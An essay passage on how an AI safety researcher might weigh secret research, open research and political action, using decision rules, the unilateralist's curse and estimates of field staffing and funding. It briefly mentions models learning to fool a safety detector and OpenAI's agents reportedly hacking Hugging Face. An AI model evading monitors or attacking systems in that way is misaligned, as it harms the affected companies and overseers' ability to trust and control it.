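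Even a forecast with a clear outcome can be hard to test. Neyman gave a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Bores lost by more than that, but this was the likely result whether the true chance was 0.8%, 1.6% or 3.2%. It would take hundreds of similar forecasts to tell these apart, and halving the 1.6% would halve Neyman's estimate of what a donation could achieve.

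## When does low downside risk decide the choice?

When nobody can measure how much harm a route might do, it is tempting to choose the one least likely to do any. In the worked example that is secret research, which had an expected harm of 0.2 units, against 2.0 for open research and 3.0 for political action. Whether this is a good reason to choose it depends first on how much benefit the researcher gives up. (The numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.)

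### What dominance requires

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The researcher can discard a dominated option without estimating any probabilities, because nothing she might learn would make it the better choice.

In the example, secret research is better than open research when the harm multiplier, k, is 1 or 2, but at k = 0.5 it is worth 0.9 units and open research is worth 1.5. Secret research therefore doesn't dominate open research, and would do so only if she could rule out every k below 0.83. Across those three values of k, the only option it dominates is doing nothing.

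A looser test, stochastic dominance, takes probabilities into account. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) says that one option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Open research has a 5% chance of gaining 50 units, compared with 2% for secret research, but secret research has a 99% chance of doing no harm, compared with 90% for open research. Neither dominates, so the choice still depends on weighing the benefit against the harm. A low chance of harm can't be enough by itself, since doing nothing has the lowest chance of harm.

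Secret research is the better choice when publication adds nothing to the benefit. If p were 5% and B were 50 for both secret and open research, secret research would offer the same chance of success with less chance of harm, so it would stochastically dominate. For example, a researcher might find a fault in one company's monitoring system and have a reliable contact there. Publishing would help nobody else and would reveal the fault to attackers. The benefits couldn't be equal for a training method that five competing companies all need.

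### Harms that may be far larger than estimated

In the example, each route's value falls linearly as k rises, so its expected value depends only on the average k. Secret research beats political action whenever that average is above 1.07. Even a risk-neutral researcher would therefore prefer secret research if she thinks the harms are more likely to be much larger than her estimate than much smaller.

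Suppose she is 95% sure that k is 1, but sees a 5% chance that the harms are ten times larger. The average k is then 1.45, which makes secret research worth 0.71 units, open research −0.4 and political action −0.35. The two routes with larger harms are now worse than doing nothing, even though her best guess about the harms hasn't changed.

Harms also have more room to grow than benefits when the baseline risk is low. With a baseline of 10%, no project can remove more than ten percentage points of risk, but one that made catastrophe certain would add 90. People can also underestimate benefits, though. If she also sees a 5% chance that every payoff is ten times larger, all the expected benefits rise by 45% and political action ranks first again. So anyone who argues from unknown harms needs to explain why benefits are less likely to be underestimated by as much.

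### The worst case and the largest regret

If the researcher can't say how likely each k is, she needs a rule that works without probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, she picks the option whose lowest possible value is highest. Under the regret rule, she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret at a given k is how much worse it is than the best option at that k.

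| Option | Regret at k = 0.5 | Regret at k = 1 | Regret at k = 2 | Largest regret | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret research | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Open research | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| Political action | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Doing nothing | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 |

Secret research comes first under both rules. This result is less solid than it looks, because both rules depend on which cases she includes.

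If she also considers k = 6, secret research is worth −0.2 in that case, open research −9.5 and political action −14. Doing nothing is still worth 0, so under the worst-case rule she would stay out of the field, however unlikely k = 6 might be. Almost any project has some chance of doing harm, so anyone who followed this rule consistently would rarely do anything. The regret rule works better here, because secret research is only 0.2 units worse than doing nothing at k = 6 and its largest regret is still 1.6.

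The regret rule goes wrong at the other end of the range. Suppose k could be anything from 0 to 2. At k = 0 there are no harms, so secret research is worth 1 unit, open research 2.5 and political action 4, and secret research's largest regret rises to 3.0. Open research now has the smallest largest regret, at 2.1, although it isn't the best route at any k. If political action then became impossible, the largest regrets would be 1.5 for secret research and 2.1 for open research, so she would switch to secret research, which is odd because she wasn't going to choose political action anyway.

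A milder rule gives some weight to both the best and the worst case. Greaves and colleagues describe it as one model of ambiguity aversion, which means disliking gambles whose probabilities are unknown. If α is the weight on the worst case, an option scores

α × worst value + (1 − α) × best value

When k is between 0.5 and 2, secret research scores higher than political action if α is above 0.38. Someone who weighted the best and worst cases equally would therefore choose secrecy, which makes this a better argument for secrecy than the pure worst-case rule. But α measures that person's temperament, and evidence about AI can't determine what it should be.

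### Harm that nobody can undo

Publication is irreversible, so a researcher who waits can still choose whether to publish. The value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives is called option value. It can justify waiting even when publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average.

Suppose her detector is equally likely to do 8 units of good or 6 units of harm once published. Publishing it now has an expected value of 1. If she could learn which it would do from a year of private tests, and the delay cut the benefit from 8 to 6, waiting would have an expected value of 3, because she would publish only if the detector was beneficial. The option value exceeds the expected loss from the delay by 2 units.

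Real tests are less reliable. Suppose she publishes whenever the tests look favourable, and they are right only 60% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 units, less than publishing now. The tests must be right more than two thirds of the time to justify the delay. She should therefore know what she is waiting to find out, such as whether models trained against the detector learn to fool it.

Legislators can repeal a bad law, or give it an expiry date that forces them to reconsider it, which makes political action look more reversible. But repeal wouldn't win back a party that a campaign had turned against AI safety, or take away the money donors had given to the campaign's opponents. A small private meeting with a Senate office keeps more options open than a national advertising campaign.

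### When any one person can act

Low downside risk matters more when many people could each release the same dangerous result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such results come out too often even if everyone means well, because the person with the most optimistic estimate of the value of release decides for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

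Imagine that ten researchers have independently built the same detector, and that publishing it would really be worth −1 unit. Their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each publishes if her own estimate is above zero. One researcher has a 16% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of the ten makes it is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%

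With four researchers it would be about 50%, and with 30 it would be 99%. The problem is closely related to the optimizer's curse, except that here the highest estimate comes from one of several people instead of one of several options. The problem is worst for irreversible acts. Bostrom and colleagues note that people can still waste resources undoing each other's work when the acts are reversible.

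The ten researchers could protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate before acting. If true values vary as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. If all ten researchers used a threshold of 1, the chance of releasing the harmful detector would fall from 82% to 21%. At least one of them would still release a good detector, with a true value of +1, 99.9% of the time. So each person in a large group can be cautious without losing many good ideas.

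Voting works even better in this example, with only about a 0.2% chance that a majority of the ten would wrongly favour publication. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't meet should imagine how such a vote would go and follow the likely result, even if they disagree with it. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, biologists similarly paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines for resuming it at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

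An idea that ten people already have may not stay secret for long, even if one of them holds back. If the researcher doesn't publish the detector but the other nine follow their own estimates, there is still a 79% chance that one of them will publish it, though her restraint might delay the release. Secrecy works much better when everyone follows it as a shared rule, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. Both the 79% and the earlier 82% are based on the assumption that the researchers make independent mistakes. If they all read the same forums and share the same blind spots, both figures could be much closer to 16%.

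*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse depends on how a group's members reason, though people treat it as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone. A researcher about to publish could ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favour, and lower her estimate of the value of publishing. Bostrom and colleagues agree that perfectly rational people would do this, but doubt that real people can do the calculation reliably. Their doubt seems fair, since the researcher may not know how many others have the idea.

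Another objection, from *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that Bostrom and colleagues, who introduced the idea of the curse, couldn't show that more conformity would have improved the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons.

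The historical examples that Bostrom and colleagues give support different conclusions. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying they "could do little harm", and their descendants devastated farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and at first told nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and colleagues say started Britain's bomb project. He later came to think he had overestimated the German threat. We can't tell from these cases whether unilateral action does more good than harm overall, but Austin's is a fair warning about small actions that nobody can reverse.

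The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Szilard's secrecy pact required every major laboratory to agree, so the least convinced laboratory could stop it. An international AI treaty could fail in the same way.

Political action has some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because a bill becomes law only after many legislators vote for it. The campaign around the bill has much less, since any group can run an advertisement that makes the whole cause look partisan. Secret projects are vulnerable too. If any one of thirty members can reveal the work, whether it stays secret depends on the member who is most optimistic about revealing it.

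### How safe is the world already?

A low downside matters most when the world is likely to be safe anyway. For example, suppose a drastic action would make the probability of catastrophe 50%, whatever it was before. It would add 40 percentage points if the baseline risk were 10%, but remove 40 if the baseline were 90%.

The same is true of less extreme actions if safety depends on reaching some minimum. On his blog, MacIver (2014) discusses such problems, including elections, where a candidate needs enough votes to win but gains nothing from extra ones. He advises first getting a strategy's average result above the minimum, if possible, and then making the results as predictable as possible. If the average can't be above the minimum, a less predictable strategy may be better.

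Suppose AI will be safe only if the world reaches a certain amount of safety work and good regulation, measured in units. A steady action adds 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A bold action adds nothing on average, but has a standard deviation of 10. Both results are normally distributed. The table gives the chance that the world ends up safe.

| Where the world would be otherwise | Doing nothing | Steady action | Bold action |
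|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units short | 0% | 0.0003% | 16% |
| 1 unit short | 0% | 50% | 46% |
| 3 units above the minimum | 100% | 98% | 62% |

The bold action is better than the steady one whenever the world is more than 1.25 units short, even though the bold action achieves less on average. A losing football team takes similar risks near the end of a match, since losing by three goals is no worse than losing by one. In the bottom row, even the steady action does harm, because units above the minimum are worth nothing and the action has a small chance of pushing the world below it.

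This doesn't add a separate reason to her expected-value calculation, because B and H already measure changes in the probability of catastrophe and so should reflect how safe the world is. It would be a mistake to estimate them for a hopeful world and use them in a desperate one, or vice versa.

The researcher also doesn't know which row she is in. If the world is either 10 units short of the minimum or 3 units above it, the bold action beats the steady one only if the shortfall is at least 69% likely, and beats doing nothing only if it is at least 71% likely. Someone who feels desperate therefore needs to be fairly sure that the situation is desperate before choosing the bold action.

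Misjudging how far the world is from being saved can lead to a much worse choice. If the world is 10 units short, a reckless plan that subtracts 15 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, has a 0.6% chance of saving it, which is still far better than the steady action's chance. But if the world is only 1 unit short, the plan's chance is about 5%, while the steady action's is 50%. People who think everything else has failed may also have missed other ways to succeed, which a violent or deceptive plan could ruin. If anyone can take such a gamble alone, the most pessimistic person will usually move first, which is another version of the unilateralist's curse.

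MIRI's turn towards policy fits this reasoning, because MIRI gave up steady progress in research once it thought research would come too late. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 10% could accept MIRI's logic and still choose the route with less potential for harm.

### Fear of catastrophe and fear of causing it

Two people who call themselves risk-averse can want opposite things, because they can mean different things by it. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst states of the world from wanting to avoid having no effect or causing harm oneself. The second is often called difference-making risk aversion.

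In the worked example, the first kind gives secret research no special advantage. If all that matters is whether a catastrophe happens, someone who dreads it should want its probability as low as possible, and V already measures how much each route lowers it. At k = 1 she should choose political action, despite its 15% chance of harm. Her dread could change the ranking only if some catastrophes were much worse than others and the routes affected them differently.

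Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to a low chance of harm, but Greaves and colleagues argue that it can lead people to choose what is worse for the world. In a version of their example, an AI treaty has an even chance of passing. Without either of two possible projects, the world will have 10 units of safety if the treaty passes and none if it fails. One project adds 10 units either way. The other adds nothing if the treaty passes and 22 units if it fails.

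| | Treaty passes | Treaty fails |
|---|---|---|
| World with the first project | 20 | 10 |
| World with the second project | 10 | 22 |

The second project stochastically dominates the first, because both give the world a 50% chance of having 10 units, and in the other half of cases the second gives it 22 units instead of 20. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference may still choose the first.

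The preference can also make a group do worse. In another of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little damage, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives and do no damage. But if each worries about being the one who achieves nothing, both will choose the safe project, which saves the same four lives but causes the damage.

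Fear of achieving nothing is a poor reason to prefer secrecy. In the worked example, secret research has a 97% chance of neither success nor harm, compared with 81% for political action, assuming success and harm never happen together. Someone who mainly has this fear might choose politics instead, though secrecy might still suit someone more worried about doing damage.

*Better difference-making views* proposes ways to keep some concern for one's own effect without these results, such as no longer using inaction as the only baseline. Greaves and colleagues also concede that "doing nothing" may not have a clear meaning. For example, keeping quiet about the detector can have consequences too.

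She might still think that causing a death is morally worse than failing to prevent one. Greaves and colleagues leave room for moral reasons like this, and deny only that they come from wanting the world to go better. She should then consider how acting on such a reason would affect other people. Choosing secret research over political action gives up only 0.2 units of expected benefit at k = 1, but 1.6 units at k = 0.5. If each unit is a hundredth of a percentage point, giving up 1.6 units raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 6,250, for everyone else as well as for her.

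## How should people and money be divided among the routes?

So far the researcher has been choosing only for herself. If everyone in AI safety copied her choice, they would all end up on one route, where most of them would add much less than the first few did. The first lobbyist to visit a Senate office can explain what a safety test is, while the fiftieth mostly repeats the explanation. Because of these diminishing returns, the best route for one more person can differ from the route that is most valuable overall. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.)

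### An allocation of 100 people

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts that in a field with many separate problems, the total benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources. Each doubling of resources then adds the same benefit, so going from 10 people to 20 achieves as much as going from 100 to 200. The prediction fits data on drug approvals and past research. Cotton-Barratt (2014) was less sure that the method in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* would work for political lobbying. A campaign for a single bill may not follow the logarithmic rule, since 59 Senate votes can be worth no more than 40 if the bill needs 60.

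Suppose 100 people follow the rule, and each route's weight is its expected value in the original worked example. If nₛ, nₒ and nₐ are the numbers of people in secret research, open research and political action, then

total value = 0.8 ln nₛ + 0.5 ln nₒ + 1.0 ln nₐ

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more person adds roughly the route's weight divided by the number of people already there. As long as those amounts differ, somebody could do more good by moving, so the best split makes them equal:

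0.8 ÷ nₛ = 0.5 ÷ nₒ = 1.0 ÷ nₐ

The weights add up to 2.3, so political action gets 1.0 ÷ 2.3 of the people, or about 43%. Secret research gets 35% and open research 22%.

Small departures from this split cost little. It is worth 8.15 on this scale, and an even split is worth 8.07. Sending 98 people into politics and leaving one on each of the other routes is worth only 4.58. The harm multiplier, k, makes a much larger difference:

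| Harm multiplier (k) | Secret research | Open research | Political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| 1 | 35 | 22 | 43 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 2, only secret research is still better than doing nothing. Diminishing returns are a reason to divide people and money only among routes worth taking.

### What the next person should do

Now suppose 35 of the 100 people already work in secret research, 5 in open research and 60 in politics. One more person would add about 0.02 units in secret research, 0.09 in open research and 0.02 in politics. Open research has the lowest weight, but a new person would add the most there because so few people are doing it. *Effective altruism and free riding* suggests imagining the ideal division of the whole world's effort, then working where the shortage is greatest and where you have the most to offer compared with other people.

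A person's skills can matter more than which route is short of people. Someone who would be ten times as productive in politics as in open research should go into politics, even though it already has more people. At the ideal split, one more person adds 0.023 units on any route, so even a small difference in skill should decide which route someone takes.

People who cooperate should also compare their strengths with each other's. Suppose a senior researcher could produce 10 units in research or 8 in politics, and a junior colleague could produce 2 in research or 6 in politics. The senior researcher is better at both, but together they produce the most, 16 units, if the senior researcher does research and the junior colleague goes into politics. Todd's *How can we best work together as a community* gives a real example. Todd ran the careers charity 80,000 Hours while his friend Matt earned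 money and became one of its largest early donors. If both had earned money, the charity wouldn't have existed, and if both had worked there, it would have grown more slowly.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up the three routes' results as if each were useful by itself. Suppose a safety method is useless without a law requiring it, and the law is useless without a method. If each of 100 people adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of getting whichever one they work on, an even split gives a 40% chance of each and a 16% chance of both. With 90 people in research and 10 in politics, the chance of both falls to about 6%.

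The routes can also fail for the same reason. If each has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe and their failures are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one works. But suppose there is an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives too soon for any of them to work, and that each has a 50% chance otherwise. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 17.5%. Dividing people among three slow projects therefore gives little protection against fast AI progress. People worried about this would want some work that produces results within a year or two, or that gives slower projects more time.

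The routes are also vulnerable because they depend on the same donors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for more than half of the funding forecast for the year in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). If its grantmakers misjudge something, research groups and policy groups could both suffer.

### Where people work now

Dickens's review for Rethink Priorities covers 34 areas of work and identifies 77 organisations. Its main finding is that too few people do implementation-focused advocacy, such as drafting laws and persuading officials to adopt them. Rethink Priorities' summary of the review cites "quick estimates" that this work gets less than 10% as much money as research, but Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the difference. He spent three months on the review and has no background in policy, though he interviewed people who do.

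In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, counted the researchers and advocates at organisations working on AI governance in the United States. Using the organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, he found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He relied on job titles, so a "policy analyst" was a researcher and a "communications director" was an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors and students, and everyone doing technical research.

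Green-Lowe also left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He had an obvious interest in the result, and he kept the list of names private, so readers can't check how he classified people. Still, a few mistakes wouldn't close the gap. He calculated that the ratio would be about three to one even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy.

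*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worldwide work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If all 500 are doing political work, politics has 45% of the field, close to the 43% in the worked example. But many of them are academics or officials. One version of the post's table lists only 79 people at organisations labelled as advocacy, about 7% of the total. With the other two weights unchanged, 7% would be the right share only if political action had a weight of about 0.1 instead of 1.0. Whether politics is short of people therefore depends heavily on whether writing reports about AI law counts as political work.

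The count covers people at known safety organisations, and commenters pointed out that it misses many academics and Chinese groups. It probably misses company staff too. It lists 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, while Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the safety staff at those companies and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, and says she didn't define safety work precisely. None of these counts separates secret from open research, so they can't show how far the field is from any ideal split between the two.

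### Where the money goes

Funding has grown much faster than staff. These are Manifund's estimates as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
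| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

The total rises from about $570 million to $1.85 billion. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other, and the OpenAI Foundation has not yet published a list of its grants in this area.

Most of the money with a known purpose goes to research and training. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it will commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and building up the field, up from $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It gives no figure for policy. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

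*Stop donating to AI safety research* contrasts grants of this kind with the $310,000 that the largest AI safety lobbying group spent on lobbying in 2025. The AI industry spent more than $100 million. Much of the industry's lobbying had nothing to do with catastrophes, and the comparison leaves out safety groups' election spending, which was far larger than their lobbying spending. The post also undercounted Coefficient Giving's policy grants. It found three among 158, and a commenter named five more, each over $1 million. But all of those went to charities, which American law bars from large-scale lobbying.

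The same law partly explains the imbalance. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to groups that lobby without limit. According to the post, someone with an income of $5 million who gives a charity $1 million is only $658,750 poorer after the deduction. If she gave that amount to a lobbying group instead, each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to research to match it. That is a modest requirement if lobbying is as neglected as the post claims. Large foundations face tighter legal limits, which leaves more of the opportunity to individual donors.

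### Is research or advocacy scarcer?

Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to 1,000 builders but two builders don't need five. In his view, about 60 advocates can't use the ideas of 200 researchers. He also found that many politicians lacked very basic information. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, which he could tell them without any new research.

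The comparison works less well for technical research, because engineers can use a safety method without any advocate's help, and a published result remains useful for years. It also assumes that the surveyors already know how to survey. In one online debate, a participant thought humanity might well lose control of AI because nobody had developed or applied existing ideas, including some that companies would have to build into an expensive training run. The other put the chance that existing ideas could control superintelligence without a slowdown at 5% or less. Someone who agrees with the second view could conclude either that research is much too scarce or that only political action can give researchers enough time.

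Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. It extended the deadline for one set of grantmaking jobs because too few people applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Advocacy may instead be short of jobs. In a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported looking for a role in AI safety and finding almost none. One person's search is weak evidence, but it suggests that a skilled researcher should consider doing research while a donor pays for advocacy.

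Advocacy may not stay neglected for long. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to build a team for American AI policy, so a donor deciding in 2027 shouldn't rely on figures from 2025.

### How the routes affect one another

Campaigners need evidence that legislators can check. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical safety group, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A campaigner can cite a published investigation like that as evidence of an actual failure, but if it were confidential, legislators would have to take her word for it. Political action can also make research more useful. A company that won't pay for an expensive safety method may adopt it if a law makes its competitors do the same.

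Secrecy can damage the trust that political work depends on. Green-Lowe criticised groups that work on catastrophic AI risk but present themselves as ordinary think tanks. He argued that politicians who believe this have no particular reason to call these groups in an AI emergency, and politicians who see through it won't trust them. Financial interests can raise similar suspicions. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds.

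A partisan campaign could damage unrelated research. If a group measures what AI models can do and also attacks one party's candidates, that party's legislators may dismiss the measurements. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants says it doesn't want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. Putting research and campaigning in separate organisations gives some protection, though less if the same donors fund both.

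### Which should come first?

A researcher can also take the routes in turn. She could test her detector privately with one company, publish the results once she knows whether models learn to fool it, and then ask legislators to require such tests. Suppose a testing law has a 4% chance of passing if she lobbies now and an 8% chance if she lobbies after publishing, but Congress has a 30% chance of finishing its bill before she publishes. Waiting gives her a 5.6% chance (70% of 8%), which is better than lobbying now. If Congress were more than 50% likely to finish first, she should start lobbying immediately.

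Some campaigners want politics to come first. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an organiser from the campaign group PauseAI argues that meaningful technical safety work will come only after a pause in AI development. But regulators would need a way to judge when it was safe to end the pause, and research done beforehand could provide one. Dickens describes the opposite order, in which experts spend 10 to 20 years agreeing on policies before anyone campaigns for them, but thinks this would probably take too long.

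One policy he likes would let both kinds of work proceed at the same time. Companies would have to stop training larger models when a specified warning sign appeared, and could resume once they had added specified protections. Legislators could pass the basic rule now and let an agency update the warning signs and protections as researchers learn more. The researcher could then keep testing her detector in private without missing the chance to influence the law.
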